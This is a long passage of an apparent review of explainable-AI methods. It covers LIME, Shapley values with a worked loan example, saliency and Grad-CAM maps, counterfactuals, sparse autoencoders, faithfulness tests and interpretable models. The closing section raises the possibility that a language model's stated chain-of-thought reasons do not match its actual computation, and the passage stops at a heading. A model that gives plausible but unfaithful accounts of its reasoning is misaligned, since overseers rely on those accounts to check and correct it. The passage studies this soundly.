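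LIME users still have to choose the size of the neighbourhood, how many features to show and what counts as a feature. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out that a local approximation trades accuracy against simplicity and against the size of the region it covers. They found that such models could give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance even when there was only one variable. LIME's random sampling adds further variation. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME also cannot reveal some kinds of behaviour. For example, greying out patches of a photograph cannot show that a model labels sepia-toned images "retro", because the tone is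 in every patch.

Because LIME explains one case at a time, Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure that selects a few cases whose explanations together cover the most important features, avoiding cases that repeat one another. This saves time, but it may miss rare kinds of error.

### Sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus a score for each feature. They set three requirements for the scores. The base value and the scores should add up to the model's output, and an absent feature should score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's score should not fall.

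The only scores that meet all three requirements are the Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way of dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP.

An invented loan application shows the calculation. The bank's program computes a probability of approval from an applicant's income, debt and missed payments. This applicant has a fairly good income, substantial debt and one missed payment. The table gives the probability when the program is given only some of these facts.

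| Facts the program knows | Approval probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.60 |
| Debt | 0.40 |
| Missed payment | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.55 |
| Income and missed payment | 0.45 |
| Debt and missed payment | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.20 |

A real model usually cannot run with facts missing, so the software computes each partial figure by keeping the known facts fixed and averaging the model's output over values the unknown ones might take. When no facts are known, this gives the average for all applicants, 0.50.

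The effect of a fact depends on which facts the program has already been given. Debt lowers the probability by 0.10 if it is added first (from 0.50 to 0.40) but by 0.20 if it is added after the missed payment (from 0.30 to 0.10). The Shapley value therefore averages a fact's effect over every possible order.

| Order in which the program learns the facts | Income | Debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
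| Income, debt, missed payment | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Income, missed payment, debt | +0.10 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Debt, income, missed payment | +0.15 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Debt, missed payment, income | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Missed payment, income, debt | +0.15 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| Missed payment, debt, income | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Average | +0.117 | −0.158 | −0.258 |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

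φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include feature i, and v(S) is the program's output given only the features in S. The sum runs over all such sets, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. For income, the score is ⅓ × 0.10 + ⅙ × 0.15 + ⅙ × 0.15 + ⅓ × 0.10 = 0.117. Before rounding, the three scores sum to −0.30, which is this applicant's 0.20 minus the average applicant's 0.50.

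The missed payment's score of −0.258 is an average of effects that range from −0.15 to −0.35. An officer who sees only the average will not learn that the missed payment counts more heavily against the applicant when the program is also given the debt. The scores also depend on the comparison group, so the same file would get different scores if it were measured against approved applicants instead of all applicants.

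Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as features are added. Three features have eight possible combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so software estimates the scores from a sample of combinations. One estimation method, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, using weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the three requirements. It commonly assumes that features are independent. The software may then fill in an unknown debt by pairing a low income with another person's very large mortgage, so the explanation depends partly on the model's output for a person who is unlikely to exist.

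### Heat maps for images

For an image, scoring features means scoring pixels or regions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how much a network's score for a category, such as "dog", would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, which the network's developers already use in training, so one backward pass through the network is enough. For the pixel in row i and column j, the map shows

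Mᵢⱼ = max |∂S/∂I|

where S is the score, I is the pixel's value, and the maximum is over its three colours. Bright areas in the resulting saliency map are those where a tiny change would alter the score most. Because the formula discards the sign, nobody can tell from the map whether a bright pixel supported "dog" or counted against it. A tiny change can also have little effect even when removing the whole object would have a large one, much as a single drop makes no difference to a glass that is already overflowing.

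Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with larger regions. The later layers of an image network contain grids called feature maps, each of which records where some pattern, perhaps fur or an ear, occurs in the image. Grad-CAM first finds a weight for each feature map k by averaging the gradient of the category's score over all Z cells of the grid:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ

It then adds up the maps, multiplied by their weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

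heat map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

In some common networks the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over the picture. A radiologist would see which part of a scan raised the score for "pneumonia", but not which parts lowered it. The radiologist also couldn't tell from the map whether the network had responded to the lung tissue or to a tube lying across it.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on images altered imperceptibly to fool a network. The network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner" for a picture of a dog and a cat, yet Grad-CAM's heat maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the right animals. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but it also shows that Grad-CAM can draw a sensible-looking map for a category that the network gives almost no probability. Such a map is therefore poor evidence to an overseer that the network's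 prediction is sensible.

### Finding a change that reverses the result

Attribution methods describe the result a person got, while counterfactual explanations describe how to get another. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) treats this as the main difference between counterfactuals and methods such as LIME and Shapley values. Wachter and colleagues proposed searching for the nearest altered input x′ that would give the desired output y′. The search minimises

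λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original application and d is the distance between the two. The first term pulls the output towards the desired one, and the second keeps the changes small. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

A distance measure has to account for each feature's scale, because a change of 1,000 is small for income but enormous for missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing the size of the change in each feature by that feature's spread, measured as the median distance of its values from their median, and adding up the results. This measure tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which makes them easier to follow. It fails when more than half of people have the same value for a feature, because the spread is then zero and the calculation would divide by zero.

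Their own example shows how much the results depend on such choices. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With a cruder distance measure, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's suggested grade average was 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Scaling the features corrected the unrealistic grades.

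The exercise also exposed a bias. The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it shows only one of the ways to change the result. They thought large-scale statistical analysis was better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

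Images are harder to explain this way because the smallest change that makes a network relabel one is often invisible to people, which makes the explanation correct but useless. Attackers use almost the same calculation to fool networks.

Suppose the bank approves applications with a probability of 0.50 or more. The loan applicant from the previous calculation owes 12,000. The software tries smaller debts while keeping fixed the applicant's income and the missed payment, which the applicant cannot undo. At 5,000 the probability reaches 0.52, so the counterfactual explanation is, "If you had owed 5,000 instead of 12,000, the bank would have approved the loan."

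The Shapley values put the missed payment first, at −0.258, and debt second, at −0.158, yet cutting the debt to 5,000 adds 0.32. The two figures for debt differ because the Shapley value compares this applicant's debt with the debts of applicants generally and averages over what other information the program has, whereas the counterfactual compares two specific debts with everything else fixed. Someone who read only the Shapley values might reasonably conclude that the debt mattered little, or that paying off part of it could add at most 0.158. The counterfactual alone would not show applicants that the missed payment counted most against them.

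Neither explanation shows whether the refusal was correct. If the missed payment belonged to another person with the same name, the Shapley values would be the same, and a debt of 5,000 would still have secured the loan. Both explanations would accurately describe how the program used a false record. Even with accurate records, whether the decision was correct depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, and neither calculation uses information about that. The loan officer would have to check the credit file and find out how often people with similar scores repay.

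Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a similar split in American lending. Lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, usually no more than four. Official guidance suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or for all applicants, and reporting the largest shortfalls. Applicants may therefore learn about a shortfall they have no hope of fixing rather than a near miss they could easily fix. Barocas and colleagues see principal reasons as a kind of justification and counterfactuals as practical guidance, and find no natural way to choose between them.

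They also question how practical the advice is. An applicant told to earn 5,000 more might move to a better-paid job and be refused again because the model also counts length of employment. Waiting for a raise would have increased both income and length of employment. The advice also holds only if the lender does not change the model in the meantime.

Most refusals have several possible counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to disclose. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) addresses this with software that produces a set of them, favouring options that are feasible and differ from one another. One option might be to reduce the debt, and another to lengthen the repayment period. More options give the applicant more freedom, but Barocas and colleagues note that enough of them would reveal the model, which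 lenders want to keep secret.

### Similar cases

According to Mohseni and colleagues, the usual way to find similar cases is to pick the training cases closest to the current one in the model's internal representation. A neural network converts each case into a list of numbers, h(x), before it produces an output. The software computes the distance ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖ between the current case and each training case xᵢ, then shows the closest few. Two scans can be close by this measure even if their pixels differ a good deal, because the network processes them in nearly the same way.

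A doctor can compare the examples with the patient without learning any statistics. But the software does not identify which shared characteristic led it to match the cases, so the doctor may guess the wrong one. Mohseni and colleagues add that examples can mislead when the training data contain more cases of some kinds than others. For an unusual patient, the nearest case may not be very similar, but the display will look the same as it does for a typical patient unless it includes the distance.

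A further problem in lending is that the bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends them money. So if five similar people were all refused, that shows the program is consistent but provides no evidence that any of the refusals was right.

### Concepts, features and circuits

All the methods described so far explain an output in terms of the inputs. Concept-based methods instead examine the steps in between. A neural network computes its answer in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next, and these methods search those lists for patterns that correspond to concepts people already have.

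Concept activation vectors can be used to test whether a network relies on a particular concept, such as stripes when it recognises zebras. A researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the numbers at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the boundary between the two sets, and the direction at right angles to that boundary represents "stripes". For each zebra picture, the researcher multiplies the gradient of the zebra score by this direction. The product shows how the score changes when the numbers at that layer move slightly towards "stripes". The result is the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises.

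A concept bottleneck model is built to predict named concepts first, such as a bone spur on an X-ray, and to base its diagnosis only on those. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spur can correct it and see the diagnosis change, so an overseer can intervene as well as get an explanation. However, someone has to choose and label the concepts beforehand, and neither method can reveal a concept that nobody thought to include.

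Mechanistic interpretability tries to avoid that restriction by starting without a list of concepts. Single units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which in this field means directions in the internal numbers that correspond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a mention of debt. A common tool for this, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites each list of numbers, a, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary entries dᵢ and their strengths zᵢ by minimising

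‖a − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers then label an entry by reading the texts for which it is strongest. A circuit is a set of features, connected across layers, that together carry out a task.

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by switching off one of its features and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. This gives better evidence of a cause than a heat map does. But the dictionary never reproduces the original numbers perfectly, so part of the computation remains unexplained, and a label is only a person's summary of the examples they read. Even a complete circuit for the loan program would show how it processed the missed payment but not whose payment it was, so the officer would still have to find that out.

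### Explanation as dialogue

People increasingly use AI systems by talking to them. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers should therefore study explanations as conversations, in which timing, tone and earlier exchanges affect what a person understands. They imagine a 72-year-old woman who asks her health app what was worrying after it flags something for her doctor. The app replies that she reported fatigue on five of the last seven days, that her blood pressure averaged 142/91 and that her medication adherence score is 61%. The reply is accurate, but it confuses her, and she says nothing at her next appointment.

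Their position paper offers scenarios instead of a method or a test. There are broadly two ways to produce such an explanation. In one, a language model runs an explanation program and puts the result into words. For example, it might turn a score of +0.78 for prior admissions into a sentence telling the patient that past hospital visits were the strongest factor. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agent of this type that would draw on several explanation techniques and adapt its wording to the user's expertise. The answer can be no more faithful than the technique behind it, and the rewording may introduce new mistakes.

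A language model can also write its reasons directly. Mathur and Desai describe a travel assistant that recommends family-friendly parks to a user and says it did so because he had mentioned a child. The user cannot tell whether that remark affected the recommendation or whether the assistant produced a plausible reason afterwards.

Dialogue lets users ask follow-up questions again, as they could with MYCIN. A loan officer could ask where the record of the missed payment came from, or how often the program is wrong about applicants like this one. But the system can answer only if somebody has given it that information. Paterakis and colleagues found that most research explains outputs and neglects the data, the design of the analysis and the quality of the model, which an overseer would most need to ask about.

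### What the inventors offer as proof

Paterakis and colleagues also note that the field has no standard way to evaluate explanations. Researchers who propose a new method mostly present sample outputs and benchmark scores, sometimes with a small study of people recruited online.

Simonyan and colleagues showed saliency maps for a selection of photographs, then used the maps to locate objects in a competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with the winner's 29.9%, a respectable result given that their network was trained without object locations. But locating objects is a questionable test of an explanation. If a network recognises wolves by the snow around them, a faithful map should highlight the snow, which the benchmark would count as an error.

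To test Grad-CAM on people, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers heat maps for pictures containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. Workers were right 61% of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44% with an older method. Another 54 workers compared explanations from two networks and tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable. This comparison used only pictures that both networks classified correctly, so the study could not show whether heat maps help people notice mistakes.

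There is better evidence that the method helps developers. It showed that a network the researchers had trained to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles, because 78% of the doctors in its training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the pictures and retrained the network, accuracy on a new set rose from 82% to 90%. A developer who finds a fault this way can check the finding by retraining the model, but a clinician deciding about one patient usually has no comparable check.

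Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with a mathematical proof and two small surveys. In one, 30 people learned that a sickness score was 5 for a fever or a cough alone but 2 for both together, then divided the credit for a score of 2 between the symptoms. In the other, 52 people divided a prize among three men. The most common answers were closer to the Shapley values than to the results of rival methods. This suggests that Shapley values match people's ideas of fair credit when they already understand a very simple model, but overseers use explanations because they don't understand the model.

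Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow. They showed its classifications of ten more photographs, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the program, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow. But the researchers had planted a single obvious flaw, and they had no comparison group to show how many students would have spotted it on a second look without LIME.

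In another of their tests, online workers used explanations to choose between two versions of the religion classifier. Most picked the one that worked better on real web pages, even though it had scored lower on the original test data. This is good evidence that explanations can help people choose between models, but an overseer more often has to accept or reject individual outputs. None of these studies compared how many of the model's errors people caught, and how many of its correct outputs they rejected, when they saw an explanation and when they saw the output alone.

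## What proofs and computer tests show about the accuracy of explanations

Other researchers have since used computer tests and mathematics to check whether explanations are faithful. These tests need no volunteers, can cover thousands of outputs, and are not affected by how convincing an explanation sounds.

The main difficulty in testing an explanation is that there is no known correct one to compare it with. A person can check whether a network is right to label a photograph "dog" by looking at the photograph, but can't check an explanation of that label by looking at the network's millions of weights. Researchers therefore test consequences that should follow if an explanation is right.

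### Changing the input

The usual approach is to change the input and see whether the output responds as the explanation implies. The Faithfulness Estimate, one of the metrics used in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), compares each feature's score with the change in the prediction when software alters that feature. It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete alignment. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three other metrics:

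sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here, s is the model's score for the result, x is the input and R is the set of features that the explanation marks as important. In the last formula, φ is a list of attribution scores and I is a random change to the input, so infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores predict the effect of such changes. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and infidelity scores and a high comprehensiveness score.

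Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations differently. Suppose a program estimates a 90% probability that a patient has an infection, based on a nurse's note of fever, a high temperature reading and a raised white-cell count. One explanation cites only the note and another cites only the cell count. The note scores better on sufficiency, because the program would estimate 80% from the note alone and 50% from the cell count alone. But the cell count scores better on comprehensiveness. Deleting it lowers the estimate to 80%, while deleting the note changes nothing because the temperature reading carries the same information.

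Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of the three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation is supposed to show about the model, so whoever picks a metric has to justify it by the explanation's purpose. A doctor who wonders whether the note alone would have triggered an alarm needs sufficiency, while one who suspects a laboratory error needs to know what happens without the cell count. They applied this reasoning to a US bank's proposed method for choosing the reasons it gives refused applicants, and the legal setting justified some of the method's choices but did not settle others. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "95% faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor names the test and justifies using it.

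Deleting features also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason and not because the deleted feature mattered. The ROAR procedure avoids this by retraining the model without the features an explanation ranked highest, but an outside auditor usually cannot retrain the model.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, looked for explanations that could not be right, which they could do without knowing the correct ones. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so if a heat map stays the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

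The researchers started with Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and computed a heat map for a picture of a junco, a small bird. They then replaced the weights nearest the output with random numbers and computed the map again. They worked down through the network in 17 stages until nothing it had learned was left. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, using the rank order of the pixels and two measures of visual similarity. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others alone. They ran the same tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

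The plain gradient and Grad-CAM both passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation to make sharper maps and had done well with online workers, also failed.

Two methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the input, and the other, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird stayed visible through several more stages of randomization. Someone looking at the map could easily have missed that the network was broken.

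In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained networks to memorise them. These networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures and did no better than chance on new ones. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the label and looked plausible.

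Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained network, produces images very similar to some of these maps. When a method multiplies the gradient by the input, the input image remains visible in the map. A person who sees the outline of a bird may then assume that the network recognised the bird.

Later work has weakened the case against the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew roughly which area a correct map should highlight. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights but argues that a method can fail the randomization test for other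 reasons. Passing that test proves little either, since a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong both times.

Testing explanations on a random network is still useful, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are used to look for recognisable features in a network's internal numbers, on models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature from passages in which the feature was active. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones on which the feature was active. A good score is supposed to show that the description captures a real feature.

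In the larger models, scores were often similar whether the weights were trained or random. But features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, whereas those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may be describing a random network correctly, since even a random network preserves some of the structure of its input. However, a high average score does not show that researchers have found anything the model learned, and they recommend also reporting scores for a random network.

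### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same output, and the results may differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, 21 of whom said they often ran into this. The interviewees objected when methods produced different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the result. They did not mind differences in the numerical scores, because the methods use different scales.

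Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two compare how the explanations order any features a user cares about. They then applied six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, to models for tables, text and images.

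Explanation methods often disagreed. On a dataset of criminal defendants that had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, agreement depended on the unit being scored. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

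The team also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements where it was an option. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky for an overseer, because an explanation that reveals an unexpected fault is likely to look wrong. The paper's headline figure, that 86% had no principled way to settle disagreements, comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work, of whom seven used rules of thumb and five had no method.

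Later research suggests that much of this disagreement was inevitable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that many of the methods compute different quantities, so their results should not be expected to match. It proposes checking that two methods explain the same output, treat missing features the same way, use the same baseline and have run for long enough. Only a difference that remains after those checks is a real disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) traces differences to features that interact or are correlated, and describes a way to find groups of cases in which the explanations agree.

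*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another fix, which is to train the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This would reduce users' confusion somewhat, but methods that agree can still all be wrong, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of features cannot be faithful, stable and complete when two features are so closely correlated that a model can use either, and retraining from a different random start sometimes changes which one it favours. A faithful ranking must reverse when the model does, a stable ranking must not reverse, and a complete ranking must put one of the two features ahead of the other. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

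One recommendation is to average the scores over at least 25 retrained models and report ties between features that cannot be separated. This suits a scientist who wants to know which features matter in general, but it is less suitable for an auditor examining a refusal. Only one of those models made the decision, and the average may describe that model inaccurately.

### A limit on attribution scores

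Even a single, stable set of scores may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a person who wants to know whether a model's output would go up, go down or stay the same if one feature changed a little.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output over a set of comparison cases:

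Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

the score for feature j is what it would be if fⱼ were the whole model.

The theorem also requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary beyond the small range the user is asking about, xⱼ ± δ, and some comparison cases must lie outside that range. Second, the family of possible models must include models that behave in any given way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

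Now take any two ways the model might behave within the range, such as rising or falling, and any rule for choosing between them that uses only the attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's chance of being right when the model behaves in the first way, and sensitivity is its chance of being right when the model behaves in the second. Each is measured on the model for which that chance is lowest. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both. A rule can beat the coin toss on one measure only by doing worse on the other by at least as much, and anyone can get the same trade-off by guessing "rising" more often.

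Suppose a program predicts a patient's risk from blood pressure alone, and both this patient's predicted risk and the average are 20%. Completeness requires the score for blood pressure to equal the difference between the two, which is zero. Yet predicted risk could be rising or falling steeply at this patient's blood pressure, because the curve can bend at other pressures to keep the average at 20%. For any score and any two behaviours, the proof constructs a pair of models that share the score but differ in behaviour. A score of zero therefore does not mean that a feature has no effect, although researchers studying eligibility rules for cancer trials had inferred no effect from Shapley values near zero.

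The theorem concerns the worst case, so models trained on real data might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

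The theorem does not rule out every use of these methods. They still work on linear models, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. The theorem also doesn't show that Shapley values are miscalculated, only that they measure something else. A user who can run the model can instead change a feature and observe the output directly. Bilodeau and colleagues consider testing whether a model responds to any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. An auditor with access to the model could easily run this test, but a patient or loan applicant could not.

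Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the result to more kinds of explanation. They asked what a person learns from an explanation beyond the output itself. Someone who knows the output can already rule out every model that would have given a different output for this case, and the explanation lets them also rule out models that would have had a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if ruling out these further models reduces the number of possible patterns of predictions on other cases.

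By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A gradient gives the slope at one point, but a wavy enough curve can change direction immediately after that point. All three become informative for simpler models, such as trees of limited depth or functions whose slope and curvature stay below a known limit. This suggests supplying the limit along with the explanation. Someone who knows the slope and how fast it can change can work out what the model will do nearby.

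### Using models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use a model that people can read when a mistake could harm someone's health or take away their freedom. If an explanation matched a black-box model perfectly, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user may not know where. Developers can also make post-hoc explanations misleading on purpose.

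An approximation can reproduce a model's outputs while using different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores for the risk of reoffending and concluded that race influenced the scores. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog are nearly identical.

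Complicated models also make a judge's job harder. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, but a judge who sees only the score may not know to adjust for it. COMPAS also uses more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. Rudin proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well, or at least making sellers report how accurate readable models are.

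Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate when the data come as a table of meaningful features. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the models and then improving the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, but an additive model that people could read did just as well. Krishna and colleagues say complex models are often more accurate, but their own results on tabular data support Rudin. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, matched a neural network at 84% on the defendants' data and scored 74% to the network's 70% on German loan records. The loan test covered only 200 people, so the gap amounts to eight of them.

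Rudin suspects that readable models do well because many different models fit the same data about equally well, and some of these are likely to be simple. But this also means that the reasons found in one model are not the only possible reasons for a decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of these pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features. On census data, sex was sometimes among the top three features for logistic regression but not for a more complex model. An auditor would suspect discrimination with one model and not with the other, though both gave the same person the same result. The auditor can see what a readable model does, but the organisation still has to justify choosing that model.

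Images are harder, because people can't make sense of a rule about single pixels. Rudin describes a network that learns typical parts, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and classifies a new photograph by how closely its parts resemble them. It was about as accurate as the ordinary network it came from. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a design that gives an explanation for each patch of the image. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so it passes Adebayo's test. Both designs build the explanation into the calculation, which removes one source of error. But a person still has to guess why the network scored two birds' heads as similar or a patch as important, so Rudin's objection to heat maps partly applies to both.

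Large language models are a more serious problem for Rudin's proposal. They work on free text, which has no prepared table of meaningful features, and no one can read their billions of weights. Breaking such a model into simpler features does not make it readable either. Heap and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder often finds tens of thousands of features, too many to describe by hand, so researchers have another language model write the descriptions. Rudin's weaker proposal still makes sense here. Before using a language model to score people, a bank or court could have to show that a short list of rules or an additive model would do worse. For tasks that only a very large model can do, such as answering open-ended questions, there is no readable substitute to compare it with.

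### Accurate explanations that do not help

A complete list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful account of how it works, but it is useless to nearly everyone, and tests that measure only faithfulness cannot detect this problem. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a benchmark of 41 scenarios in which an evaluator uses an explanation to predict what a model will do in new situations, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may therefore face easier tests than one that describes a broader strategy. To balance this, the benchmark also uses a language model to grade how informative, relevant and fluent each explanation is, but a language model's fluency grade is poor evidence that a person, such as a tired doctor, would understand the explanation.

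The most readable heat maps are not always the most accurate. The plain gradient passed both of Adebayo's tests, but Günther and colleagues note that for ordinary image networks it often produces noisy maps that people cannot interpret. Guided backpropagation draws clear outlines but failed the tests. A hospital that relied on the tests would choose the gradient, but its radiologists might well choose guided backpropagation because they could read it. The hospital would have to try both maps with radiologists to find out whether either helps them catch the network's mistakes.

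## What tests show about language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model can explain itself in plain words, on request, about almost anything. If a loan officer asks why it recommended refusing an applicant, it will write a paragraph about the applicant's debts and then answer follow-up questions. Physicians who typed WHY into MYCIN got far less explanation than this. Reasoning models produce such an account every time, because developers train them to write out steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer.

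MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had just run, but a language model produces its stated reasoning the same way it produces all its text, by passing long lists of numbers through its layers and picking one word after another. Developers train it to predict human writing and then reward it for good answers, and neither step checks whether the reasons it writes match its internal calculation. Human writing contains many sensible reasons for refusing loans, so the model can give one regardless of what led to its recommendation.

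### The hint test

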